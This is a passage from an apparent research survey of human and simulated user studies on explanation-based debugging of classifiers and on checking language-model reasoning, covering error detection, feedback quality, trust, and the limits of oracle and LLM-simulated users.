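Global explanations avoid the sampling problem because the amount a person has to read does not grow with the dataset. The crowdworkers who judged word clouds for Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues gave 300 answers per network, and would have given the same number if the dataset had contained a million texts. But a word cloud may not show a rare bug at all. XMD's global view ranks words by their average importance in the texts that contain them, so a rare word that causes a bug can reach the top. A harmless word can also reach the top if it scored high in the only two texts where it occurs, and the user has to tell the harmful words from the harmless ones.

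### Do people describe the errors correctly?

After a tool finds a group of errors, a person still has to work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. Their model detected objects in photographs, and they did not plant faults or alter its training. They used two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of similar images with many errors. As a control, they used randomly chosen misclassified images, which are what a developer would see by looking through the errors without a tool.

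Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images. For each group, they described the kind of image the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected other images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on images of the object in general.

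| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fit the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The images from PlaneSpot fitted people's descriptions as well as those from Domino, yet half of the descriptions were wrong. In general, the number of fitting images did not predict whether a description was correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the programs look for errors, so they may pick the few broccoli pizzas that the model missed and leave out the many it recognised. The reader would then see a clear pattern that does not hold for broccoli pizzas in general.

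The three participants who saw each group also often disagreed. For the groups from the two programs, all three gave the same description in 25% of cases, and each gave a different one in 30%. A company that relied on one reader would often get a description that another reader would not have given.

Participants reported spending 30 to 55 minutes, or about 2.5 to 4.6 minutes per group, including the instructions. This excludes the researchers' work checking the descriptions, for which they went through images by hand and labelled up to 40 matches for each of 180 descriptions. They found fewer than 15 matches for 44 descriptions and excluded those descriptions from the percentages. Some of these probably concerned rare groups, so the success rates may not hold for rare bugs. Participants also did not have to say why the model failed or how to repair it. A text version of this experiment would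 be useful, since *iSEA*'s evaluation consisted of use cases on two tasks and an interview with a domain expert.

### Measured times

The 60 seconds per text in the table above comes from *XMD*. Two graduate students processed 50 texts, some by correcting the model's explanation and some by marking the important words without seeing an explanation. Correcting took about 60 seconds per text and marking about 110. At these speeds, two people working in parallel for an hour would correct 120 explanations or mark 65 texts. *XMD* simulates its curves of accuracy against annotation time from these two averages, so the curves do not show results from anyone actually working for an hour.

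The students never saw the same text in both conditions, so they couldn't benefit from practice on it, but one set of texts may have been harder than the other. Two people are also too few to estimate how much annotators differ. If one had saved 40 seconds per text and the other 60, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average saving would run from −77 to 177 seconds. The sample is enough for a rough plan that allows a minute or two per text, but not to show that annotators in general work almost twice as fast with XMD.

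*ER-Test* measured times on a larger sample, with 178 crowdworkers and 200 texts. Marking the reasons for a label took 110 seconds on average, the same as in *XMD*, and choosing a label took 141. Doing both together took 263 seconds, compared with 251 for the two tasks done separately, so combining them saved no time.

In a much larger comparison, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), 77 people without a background in machine learning had 30 minutes each to improve a naive Bayes classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into hockey and baseball. The classifier started with ten labelled messages, and another 1,185 were available. One group could only label messages, while the other also saw explanations and could add words, remove them or change their weights.

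| | Explanations | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 37 |
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the restricted word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words from the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The classifier that participants worked with performed better in the group with explanations. It initially used only ten words, and in the labels-only group it never used more. When the researchers retrained it afterwards with every word from the labelled messages, the labels-only group did better. This group had taken about 10 seconds per action, compared with 17 in the other group, and so had produced far more training data. After equal numbers of actions, the group with explanations always did at least as well. Explanations therefore help when there are few messages to label, and plain labelling may be better when messages are plentiful and easy to judge.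 The sample is large enough to make this comparison credible for lay users and a simple classifier, but participants were training a classifier from almost nothing, not looking for a rare fault.

Yao and colleagues timed each step of the human work. Their annotators, three computer science graduate students, read randomly chosen texts from the new domain. For hate speech, they took 12 seconds to label a text, 5 to inspect the explanation and 25 to write a rule if they saw something wrong. For sentiment, the same steps took 4, 2 and 14 seconds.

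| Original data → new data | Total time | Texts labelled | Rules written | Time per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval → Gab Hate Corpus | 80 min | 212 | 34 (16%) | 141 s |
| Stormfront → Gab Hate Corpus | 94 min | 285 | 40 (14%) | 141 s |
| Amazon music reviews → SST-2 | 15 min | 47 | 29 (62%) | 31 s |

A hate speech rule took 25 seconds to write but 141 seconds overall, because the annotators found nothing to correct in most texts. The three steps do not include checking, although two annotators had to verify every rule the third wrote.

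Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe this study as measuring the time needed for an equal improvement, but it mainly compares scores for equal amounts of time. The annotators wrote 34 rules in 80 minutes, in which they could have labelled about 394 texts instead. On the Gab Hate Corpus, BERT-Large reached an F1 of 46.1 with the rules and 40.7 after ordinary training on the labels. The best method that used the labels reached 43.3, which was not statistically significantly different from the result with the rules. On the second pair of datasets, the rules led by 52.2 to 48.8, a significant difference. However, the models trained with rules also received 1,400 or 1,600 random texts that the researchers treated as non-hateful, so part of the gain may come from extra data that took no human time.

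These students took 12 seconds to label a hate speech text, while the crowdworkers in *ER-Test* took 141 seconds to choose a label. The texts and interfaces differed, but such a large gap makes any estimate in hours uncertain. To find a bug that affects 0.1% of texts, an attentive reader would need about 14 hours at the students' 17 seconds per text for labelling and inspecting, and 92 hours at the 110 seconds per text that the crowdworkers needed to mark reasons.

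## How do people respond when asked to correct a model from its explanations?

Estimates of human time depend heavily on q, the chance that a reader notices a bug when shown its explanation. But a reader who notices a bug must also say what should change, and a correction that is right for one text may be wrong for others.

### What people notice

Adebayo and colleagues tested fairly directly whether people notice a model's bugs. They asked 54 people, recruited from a university mailing list, to decide whether dog classifiers were ready for sale. More than 80% of the participants reported experience with machine learning. They saw photographs from four breeds at a time, along with the predicted breeds and heat maps of the pixels that an attribution method scored as important. After rating the model, they chose a reason from four ready-made answers or wrote their own.

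In three of the four faulty conditions, the model made mistakes that anyone familiar with the breeds could see. One model's last layer had been reset. Another was trained on entirely random labels, a much cruder fault than the 10% of flipped labels in the bird-and-dog network. The third model was sound but had to classify breeds it had never seen. Participants rejected all three mainly because of their predictions, but such obvious errors left little reason to study the heat maps.

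The fourth condition says more about explanations. Adebayo and colleagues had put each breed in front of its own background, such as a waterfall or a snowfield, and they tested the model on pictures with the same backgrounds, so its predictions should have been mostly right. A majority of participants now said that the heat map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Their average ratings, from 1 to 5, depended on the attribution method:

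| Attribution method | Sound model | Model trained on the backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People rated the faulty model at least 1.5 points lower than the sound one with the first two methods, but slightly higher with Integrated Gradients. The photographs and predictions presumably did not depend on the method, so the heat maps probably made the difference. The abstract's statement that subjects "fail to identify defective models using attributions" is therefore too strong for this condition, although some participants still recommended the faulty model. The study had no group that worked without heat maps, so it cannot show how much people gained from them.

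These results may not carry over to text. People can recognise a pug at a glance, but they have to read a paragraph to know whether its label is right, and even then they can't always tell. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that lay people are generally bad at recognising deceptive reviews or identifying a text's author. Adebayo and colleagues themselves doubt that people would rely on predictions in a field they don't know. Irrelevant highlights are also easier to spot in a dog photo, where a waterfall clearly has nothing to do with the breed, than in a film review, where "movie" looks harmless.

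More detailed explanations don't necessarily help. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people were worse at detecting a model's flaws when they could see all its internals, probably because there was too much to take in.

### What people say should change

Most debugging interfaces let people give only one or two kinds of feedback. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, collected free-form feedback on explanations of an e-mail classifier. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, the most prominent suggestions were to add or remove words, change their weights, and use combinations of features. Participants drew mainly on common sense and their knowledge of English. They found explanations based on keywords or rules easier to follow than ones based on similar messages, and some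 did not understand why the absence of a word could make the classifier more certain.

People seem to want to give rich feedback. Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues report in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* that users willingly gave a lot of it. Other studies in the survey found that people dislike answering one question after another about labels. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues tried using rich feedback as constraints on training and, separately, as a second classifier alongside the main one.

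In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai et al., 2020), people taught a model a non-language task while seeing explanations of its predictions. Participants usually commented on the few features that differed most from their expectations and ignored the rest. They were also poor at correcting explanations numerically, for example by adjusting weights. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni connect this with Miller's research on everyday explanations, in which people select a few causes and seldom mention probabilities.

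When a person does not object to part of an explanation, it is hard to know whether they agree with it. Suppose a classifier relies on four words in a review, and the person objects only to the most surprising one. They may approve of the other three, or they may not have considered them. The problem is worse if they mark good reasons instead of bad ones, because a training penalty on every unmarked word would teach the model to ignore legitimate words that they did not bother to mark.

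Weights are easier to handle because the interface can let users choose only whether to raise or lower them. The system that changed weights by a fixed 20% worked this way.

Ghai and colleagues also observed anchoring: people's answers moved towards the model's judgement after they saw it. This is a problem for debugging, because people's corrections are most valuable when the model is wrong. The explanations also increased people's mental workload. How people received them depended on their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and their "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

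### Does giving feedback raise or lower trust?

When end users give the feedback, their trust in the system also matters, because they may abandon a useful system if they trust it too little or accept its mistakes if they trust it too much. Two studies from 2020 appear to disagree about the effect of giving feedback.

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) studied how crowdworkers responded to naive Bayes text classifiers. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's summary of the results, explanations of a poor classifier lowered trust and acceptance because they exposed its flaws. Trust recovered when people could also give feedback. People were most frustrated when they saw explanations but could not respond to them.

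In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 crowdworkers to review the output of a supposed face detector. There was no model, and the researchers had drawn the boxes by hand. Each worker reviewed three rounds of 30 images, 18 of which contained an error. One group corrected the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. They were told that the system would learn from their corrections, and a 45-second pause after each round made this believable. The other group only marked each result as correct or incorrect, and expected their answers to go to the researchers afterwards.

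The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%, depending on the condition. In all three conditions, people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who did not. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust a system that improved after their feedback.

The two studies compared different things. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' study, explanations of a bad model caused distrust, and giving feedback partly remedied it. In the other study, people corrected a face detector's outputs without seeing explanations of how it worked. They also differed from the comparison group in two ways, by drawing boxes and by believing that the system was learning.

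A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), separates the effect of correcting the model from the effect of believing that it updates. In the first of its three experiments, correcting boxes again lowered trust and perceived accuracy, while the belief in updates made no significant difference. In the other two, participants adjusted a list of the words most relevant to a text's topic, which is close to what people do in explanation-based debugging. Adjusting the list had no observed effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

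Honeycutt and colleagues explain the difference by subjectivity. Whether a word is relevant is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether a face is in a picture, so editing the list of words may feel like adapting the system to one's own view rather than fixing its errors. This is plausible, but the move to text also changed the medium and had participants edit reasons instead of outputs. Having people correct plainly wrong labels on texts would help separate these explanations. The evidence so far suggests that feedback can restore trust after people have seen from explanations that a text classifier is bad, and that correcting obvious errors can reduce trust, but it does not support a general rule in either direction.

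People also misjudged whether the system was changing. In the 2026 experiments its accuracy stayed constant, but participants thought it was getting worse with images and better with text. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that some people expected the system to improve after a session in which they had given no feedback. Developers therefore can't tell whether a repair worked by asking the people who suggested it.

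### Good corrections that make the model worse

Even a careful person can harm a model by judging one text at a time. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, citing Wu and colleagues (2019), warn of "local decision pitfalls", in which changes that improve individual predictions worsen the model's overall performance.

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "not a bad film at all" as negative because of the word "bad". A user strikes out "bad", and the classifier now gets this review right. But "bad" occurs in 400 of the 10,000 test reviews, and the classifier was right about 340 of them. Without the word, it corrects 30 of its 60 errors but makes 70 new ones, so it is right about only 300. Overall accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points. Ten such corrections to different words could lower accuracy by 4 points, even if each one fixes the review the user is looking at.

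One safeguard, in line with principles that Kulesza and colleagues proposed in 2015, is to show people immediately how each change affects overall performance and let them undo the change. This works only if the test data doesn't contain the shortcut. In the newsgroups experiment, someone who watched only the accuracy on the original test messages would have undone a good repair.

As a second safeguard, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend combining feedback from several people rather than relying on individuals. They also suggest letting people check and modify their feedback before it reaches the model. However, the rule for combining answers matters a great deal. Suppose ten people judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of recognising a subtle fault and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a given sound feature.

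| Rule for changing a feature | Subtle fault removed | Sound feature removed |
|---|---|---|
| At least six of ten object | 5% | 0.01% |
| At least one of ten objects | 97% | 65% |

A majority vote protects the model from careless answers but also discards what only a few people know. If three of ten reviewers are doctors and only they recognise a medical error, the other seven will outvote them. A developer could instead collect every objection and have people with the relevant knowledge check each one. Yao and colleagues did something similar by having two annotators verify the rules a third had written, which took more human time.

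### Checking the reasoning of language models

Recent user studies have moved from word scores to chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out. It is important to distinguish whether people in these studies find an explanation helpful, detect an error, or manage to repair anything.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 125 undergraduates ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten contained a planted error. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the wrong step. One group read plain text. The other groups used interactive versions, which presented the steps one at a time with coloured highlights, as lines of code, or as a diagram.

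| Format | Correct judgements | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Anyone who answered "incorrect" all ten times would have scored 90% in the first column, more than any of the groups. A higher score may therefore mean only that people had become more suspicious. Each person saw only one correct solution, which is too few to measure false alarms. The second column is better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a random guess would rarely pick the right one.

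None of the pairwise differences in time was significant. The paper also reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 13.12, for all three outcomes, which is very unlikely to be correct. Even if the gains are real, they may come from the problem summary and colours that the interactive formats added, rather than the interaction.

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) used errors that Llama 3.3 70B had made on its own. Each of 80 online participants saw two correct and two incorrect solutions. If they thought a solution was wrong, they wrote feedback, and the model tried again. One group saw ordinary reasoning, while the other saw self-contained steps with links to the facts they depended on. When someone in the second group corrected a step, the model kept the steps before it.

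The group using the new format rated it easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43) than the other group rated the ordinary format. But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% in the other group. Among people who recognised at least one error, feedback led to a right answer in 36% of cases with the new format and 60% with the ordinary one. Neither difference was significant. Only 13 of the 37 people using the new format and 24 of the 43 using the ordinary one recognised an error, so more than half of all participants missed both.

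Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits of the structured solutions, which were about three times as long. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed only how it looked, which may be why their formats did better. Their study also had a far higher share of wrong solutions, and planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own.

A similar gap between ratings and results appears in ordinary programming. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) asked 103 people to repair a short Python program with one fault. They saw either the standard error message or a language model's rewrite of it, which was either brief and practical or longer with more background. People rated the brief version as clearer and less demanding than the standard message.

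Among novices and experts combined, 60% repaired the program with the standard message, 71% with the brief version and 73% with the longer one. These differences were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Detecting a rise from 60% to 72% with the usual 80% probability would require about 240 people per group, and this study had 33 to 35.

| | Rated as more helpful | Better at detecting errors | Better at repair |
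|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with the reservations above | Not tested |
| Schröppel | Yes | No significant difference | No significant difference, for single answers |
| Moraru and colleagues | Yes | Not tested separately | No significant difference, for program code |

No one in these studies repaired a model. When a participant in Schröppel's experiment corrected a step, the correction changed one answer but not the model's weights, so the next person with a similar problem could get the same mistake. The programmers could edit the faulty line directly, an advantage that people debugging a language model lack.

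### What a simulated user would have to reproduce

Many experiments replace the feedback provider with a program. To behave like the people in these studies, it would have to:

- judge the prediction first, and rely on the explanation mainly when the prediction looks right;
- miss errors that are on the screen and sometimes object to sound reasoning, at rates that depend on the format and length of the explanation;
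- drift towards the model's answer after seeing it;
- comment on a few surprising features and leave the others unmentioned, without necessarily approving of them;
- give the direction of a change more reliably than its size;
- suggest things the interface has no place for, such as a new word or a combination of words;
- propose changes that fix the text on the screen but harm the model elsewhere;
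- differ from other simulated users in knowledge and experience, so that some never recognise a particular bug however often they see it;
- become frustrated when it cannot respond, and change its opinion of the model during a session even if the model stays the same;
- rate an explanation as helpful even when it has not improved the resulting corrections.

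## Can a programmed user stand in for a human debugger?

The four surveyed studies that simulated their users attempted almost none of this. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni treat such experiments as tests of the debugging procedure only.

Within that limit, simulation is useful because it makes experiments easier to repeat. The newsgroups experiment took about 18.6 hours of human work for each way of choosing messages. A program could repeat the whole experiment with 20 different random starting points, which would help researchers tell an improvement from luck. Researchers can also set the rate of wrong answers and raise it until the repair stops working.

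An oracle that never errs gives an upper bound on how much its kind of feedback can improve a model. If the model doesn't improve even when every answer is right, its developers can drop that update technique without recruiting anybody. But the bound doesn't cover other kinds of feedback. For example, people often want to suggest missing words as well as strike out bad ones, and a program that only strikes out words doesn't test those suggestions.

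### Where the oracle gets its answers

Koh and Liang (2017) flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training data for a spam classifier. Their explanations identified the training examples with the most influence on the model. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, describe the simulated user as a fixed rule that checks the most influential examples first. If a label was wrong, the simulated user could correct it.

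This oracle needs the true label of every example it checks. A human debugger has to decide the label by reading the message, and she may be unsure about the same messages that confused the original annotators. Randomly flipped labels are easier for her to correct, since they fall on clear and unclear messages alike. The explanation also has to lead her to more wrong labels than checking at random would. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a random sample of 200 examples will include about 20 of them.

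Teso and Kersting (2019) simulated feedback on words. They used feature selection, a statistical procedure that picks out the words most useful for predicting the label, to mark 20% of the words as relevant. When LIME listed the most important words for a prediction, the simulated user answered from this selection. A human debugger has no such list for the whole vocabulary. The list may also include words that a debugger should reject. "Posting" was an excellent predictor of atheism in the newsgroup messages, so feature selection might well have marked it as relevant.

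Other simulations use stored human rationales, as *XMD* did for film reviews. The oracle's answers therefore still depend on human work, because annotators had to mark these words beforehand. The annotators never saw the model's explanation, so it could not anchor their judgments. A word list, such as *XMD*'s list of social groups, builds in even more prior knowledge, because whoever wrote it already had a particular bug in mind.

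An oracle can also be a second model. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) repaired image classifiers with feedback from a network trained on data without the artificial shortcut. A developer with such data would have little need to debug the first network, since she could use the second one instead.

| Source of the answers | What a real debugger lacks |
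|---|---|
| True labels | Certainty about every label she checks |
| Words chosen by feature selection | A verdict on every word in the vocabulary |
| Stored rationales | Complete markings, made without seeing the model's explanation |
| Word list | Advance knowledge of the bug |
| Model trained on clean data | The clean data |

### What a few wrong answers do

Suppose a classifier uses 200 words, 40 of them bad. Removing a bad word raises accuracy on outside texts by 0.3 percentage points, and removing a good one lowers it by 0.2. (These numbers are invented, and in a real model the effects would not simply add up.) An oracle removes all 40 bad words and raises accuracy by 12 points.

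A person finds 60% of the bad words and wrongly marks 10% of the good ones. She strikes out 24 bad words and 16 good ones, which gains 7.2 − 3.2 = 4 points, a third of the oracle's gain. Her 10% error rate lowers the gain so much because good words outnumber bad ones four to one.

The oracle finishes after one round. A second person with the same error rates as the first would, on average, remove 9.6 of the 16 remaining bad words but also 14.4 good ones, so accuracy would gain 2.88 points and lose the same amount. A third person would lower accuracy by 1.4 points. An experiment with an oracle would not show that one round of human feedback is enough.

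It can also favour the wrong interface. Suppose that a second interface shows only 50 words, 30 bad and 20 good:

| Words shown | Gain with the oracle | Gain with the person |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 12 points | 4 points |
| Selected 50 | 9 points | 5 points |

The oracle does better with the full list because extra good words never mislead it, but the person does better with the short one. Although both of the oracle's figures are valid upper bounds, a developer who relied on them would choose the full list, which is worse for the person.

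Adding random errors to the oracle would correct this ranking, but only if the errors resemble people's. Three people who see all 200 words and decide by majority gain 6.9 points if they err independently, but still only 4 if they all overlook the same subtle words and object to the same harmless ones. A simulation that draws each user's errors separately assumes that the errors are independent. People with similar backgrounds are probably somewhere between these two cases.

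### SimEvals: an agent that learns from the explanation

An oracle that already has the answers cannot show whether an explanation helps anyone find them. Chen and colleagues propose a different kind of simulation, called SimEvals. Researchers first choose a question with a known answer, such as whether a model has a certain bug. They put together many cases, each containing the information a participant would see. They then train a machine learning model, the agent, to answer the question, and test it on new cases. They repeat this for each kind of explanation and once without any. If the agent is more accurate with an explanation, the explanation contains information relevant to the question.

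If the question is about a whole model, each case needs a separately trained model, because otherwise every case would have the same right answer. The agent's accuracy is a practical estimate of the theoretical limit that Guo and colleagues define, though a weak agent may miss available information.

Chen and colleagues tried three questions. The first asked what a model would output for a person in US census data, and the human results came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. The second asked whether the predicted price of a piece of furniture would rise if the piece were longer. The third asked whether a model's training data had a missing-values bug, in which the average age of 38 replaces the real ages of some high earners. For the last two, they recruited 20 crowdworkers per condition, who had 15 practice cases with feedback and 15 test cases.

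Besides LIME, the explanations were Anchors, which gives a rule that is enough to determine the prediction; SHAP, which gives scores based on Shapley values; and a generalised additive model (GAM), which predicts by adding up separate contributions from the features. The agent's results below are for the largest amount of data tested.

| Question | Information | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
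| Model's output | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Effect of more length | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Missing ages | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

The agent and the people largely agreed on which explanations were useful. LIME was clearly best for the furniture question, and SHAP and GAM were clearly better than the rest for the question about missing ages. The other differences within those two questions were not statistically significant among people. Chen and colleagues also looked at earlier work that tested both a program and people, and counted a match in only one of three cases.

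### Where the agent and the people diverged

The agent's gain did not predict how much people gained. With LIME, the agent and people both gained about 11 points on the first question, but on the second the agent gained 39 points and people gained 21. The agent already reached 94.5% after 16 examples, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues believe that many participants learned how to use LIME's scores and others never did, so the participants' average of 69.4% describes neither group well.

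People can also do worse than guessing. In the missing-ages test, those who saw only predictions scored 40.7% (95% confidence interval about 35% to 46%). An agent given useless information tends to score about 50% or higher because it learns from the right answers, whereas a person may stick with a wrong rule.

Wording also affected how participants understood the scores. In a pilot study, the researchers explained that a positive score means a measurement contributes to a high price. Several participants concluded that increasing the measurement would raise the price, which doesn't follow. The researchers shortened the instructions for the main study. They also reduced the furniture data to two measurements because people in the pilots struggled with three or more. Some of the agreement in the table may therefore come from simplifying the task to suit people.

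The agent's results also depend on details of the set-up. For the first question, LIME's display included the prediction of its own simple model, so the agent could almost read off the answer. Given only LIME's weights, it scored 91.8% after 100 examples, slightly below the 94.7% for Anchors. For the missing ages, weakening the bug changed the ranking of the methods. With the bug at 5% strength, the agent reached 81% with SHAP but only 59% with GAM, about the same as with LIME. Testing this with people would have taken many more crowdworkers.

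A poor result may come from the agent rather than the explanation. Chen and colleagues used an agent made of decision trees for the furniture question. With LIME, it scored 48% after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64, so someone who had stopped at 16 would have rejected the best explanation.

A high score can also mislead. Chen and colleagues warn that the agent ignores whether an explanation is faithful to the model. For example, if a faulty program printed an extra decimal place whenever a model had the bug, an agent could learn to use this sign, but a person would probably never notice it.

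They also tried the method on image classifiers, using a version of the wrong-label test by Adebayo and colleagues. The agent detected the bug with more than 95% accuracy from the images and predictions, but only 50% to 65% from the images and heat maps. This fits the human results, but the researchers could not recreate the misleading-background bug, the only one for which people had used the heat maps much.

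On text tasks, an agent trained only on scores and answers also lacks the general knowledge that let people reject "Posting" in the newsgroups experiment, so it may undervalue an explanation that works by prompting people to use what they know. None of the three main tests involved text or repairing a model.

### Do simulated effects hold with people?

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) made predictions by simulation and then tested them with people. They compared properties of explanations rather than named explanation methods. A faithful explanation closely reproduces the model's behaviour, a sparse one gives weight to few features, and a robust one changes little between similar inputs.

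The simulated user, called a proxy user, was deliberately limited. It was a decision tree with at most two levels, trained on ten examples, and it saw numbers rounded to one significant figure. A second version represented a person with little time by using only the two largest weights when it had to combine features with their weights.

The researchers simulated 18 combinations of task, model and proxy user. Ten showed differences between explanations, and they chose four of these for the human study. People played a game in which they examined imaginary aliens and had to predict a diagnosis, with or without time pressure, say whether a changed measurement would raise a risk score, or decide whether a doctor had relied on a forbidden trait. They got the same training examples and test questions as the proxy users.

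The simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Results from all participants confirmed 7 of them and reversed none. For the forbidden trait, faithful explanations worked best, as predicted. Under time pressure, none of the five predicted differences was significant. According to the abstract, real users confirmed that people with a limited "cognitive budget" tend to prefer simple explanations, but this claim is based on the better-performing participants.

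The conditions had a median of ten people each, so the study would have missed many real differences, and some of the ten unconfirmed predictions may be correct. The lack of reversals is also weak evidence, because the statistical tests were one-sided and could detect only differences in the predicted direction. Nofshin and colleagues had also chosen conditions in which the simulation showed a clear effect, and favoured test questions likely to reveal it. The analysis included only the 156 of 287 recruits who passed the comprehension checks.

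Thirteen of the 17 differences held among the better-scoring half of participants in each condition. The researchers point out that people seemed to fall into two groups, those who worked out how to use the explanation and those who were guessing. This is plausible, and it resembles the split in the furniture test. But selecting participants by score also makes the scores within each condition look more uniform than they are, which makes differences appear more significant.

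A simulation's prediction may be correct for an unexpected reason. Robust explanations worked best for the risk score, as the simulation had predicted, but some participants who saw them described ignoring them and did well by working out the rule from the examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easy to ignore.

For the forbidden trait, people even did better than the proxy user. Many people saw that the right rule was to check whether the trait's weight was exactly zero, while the decision tree learned a higher cut-off that happened to fit its ten training examples. So a proxy user that has to learn its task does not give an upper bound on human performance, unlike an oracle with the right answers.

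The two studies support using simulation to screen explanations before a human study. If a capable agent with plenty of examples can't answer the question from an explanation, and the question doesn't require outside knowledge, most people probably can't either. In the furniture test, SHAP and GAM added little for the agent and nothing measurable for people. When the agent succeeds, the explanation may help people as much, half as much or not at all, so researchers still have to test it with people.

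Even screening has had only limited testing. The four conditions in Nofshin and colleagues' human study allow 24 comparisons between pairs of explanations. The simulation predicted no difference in only seven of these, and people showed no difference in those seven either. The researchers did not follow up the eight combinations that had no effect in simulation, so it is not known how often the simulation would discard a useful one.

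### Comparing the feedback with random answers

A simulation can also include a user that answers at random, a control that would be hard to run with people. Bender and colleagues included one in their work on image classifiers. Their method alters an image to change the classifier's prediction. A "teacher" then says whether the alteration changed what the class really depends on. If it changed only an irrelevant feature, the researchers add the altered image to the training data with its original label and retrain the classifier.

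One experiment compared four teachers on simple artificial images of a square on a background. The brightness of the square determined the class, but the brightness of the background was correlated with the class in the training data. One teacher was the network trained without this shortcut, one was a human, and one used a mask of the relevant pixels. The fourth accepted or rejected each altered image with equal probability.

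After one round, the first three had improved the classifier, and the oracle network had improved it most. The random teacher, which served as a control, reduced the classifier to guessing. The improvement therefore required correct answers, not just retraining on additional images.

The random teacher does not fully settle that question, because it added images with wrong labels, which can themselves do harm. A fairer test of the extra images would add the same number with correct labels but without feedback. The study ran something close to this in a separate test with a stronger shortcut. Ordinary image augmentation raised average accuracy across the four combinations of class and shortcut from 51.1% to 54.9%, while the full method reached 94.5%.

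The human teacher's good result may not carry over to harder tasks. Anyone can see whether a square has become brighter, but another of the study's datasets shows egg follicles from rat ovaries, where a teacher has to look for a layer of cells around the egg while ignoring the follicle's size. The researchers used the oracle for most of their experiments, partly because it is impractical for people to judge thousands of images.

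In the invented example with 200 words, a matching control would be to remove 40 words at random, about 8 bad and 32 good, which would lower the score by 4 points. The person raised the score by 4 points, so her judgement made a difference of 8 points, twice the gain found by comparing the model before and after her changes.

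## How closely do users simulated by language models match people?

The simulated users described so far followed fixed rules, looked up the right answers or, like the agent in SimEvals, learned one narrow task. A language model has general knowledge, so it can recognize that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism and explain its objection in a sentence. Experimenters can also tell it to act as if it were impatient or knew nothing about medicine, but it may not behave as an impatient person or a layperson would. Most of the evidence on this comes from conversations with assistants and agents, in which nobody inspects an explanation of a model.

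### Prompting and training a simulated user

The simplest way to simulate a user is to prompt a language model with a description of the person, the task and the conversation so far, and ask for the person's next message. In a debugging experiment, researchers would show the model an explanation and ask which words the classifier should ignore.

They can also train a model on records of real conversations with the roles reversed, so that it learns to write the user's side. Training then maximises

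Σₜ log P(uₜ₊₁ | cₜ),

where cₜ is the conversation up to turn t and uₜ₊₁ is what the real user wrote next. This makes the model sound more like a person. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, combined ten statistics on vocabulary and sentence structure into one score, with 1 for a perfect match to human text. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.51 when prompted to play a user and 0.86 after training on real conversations.

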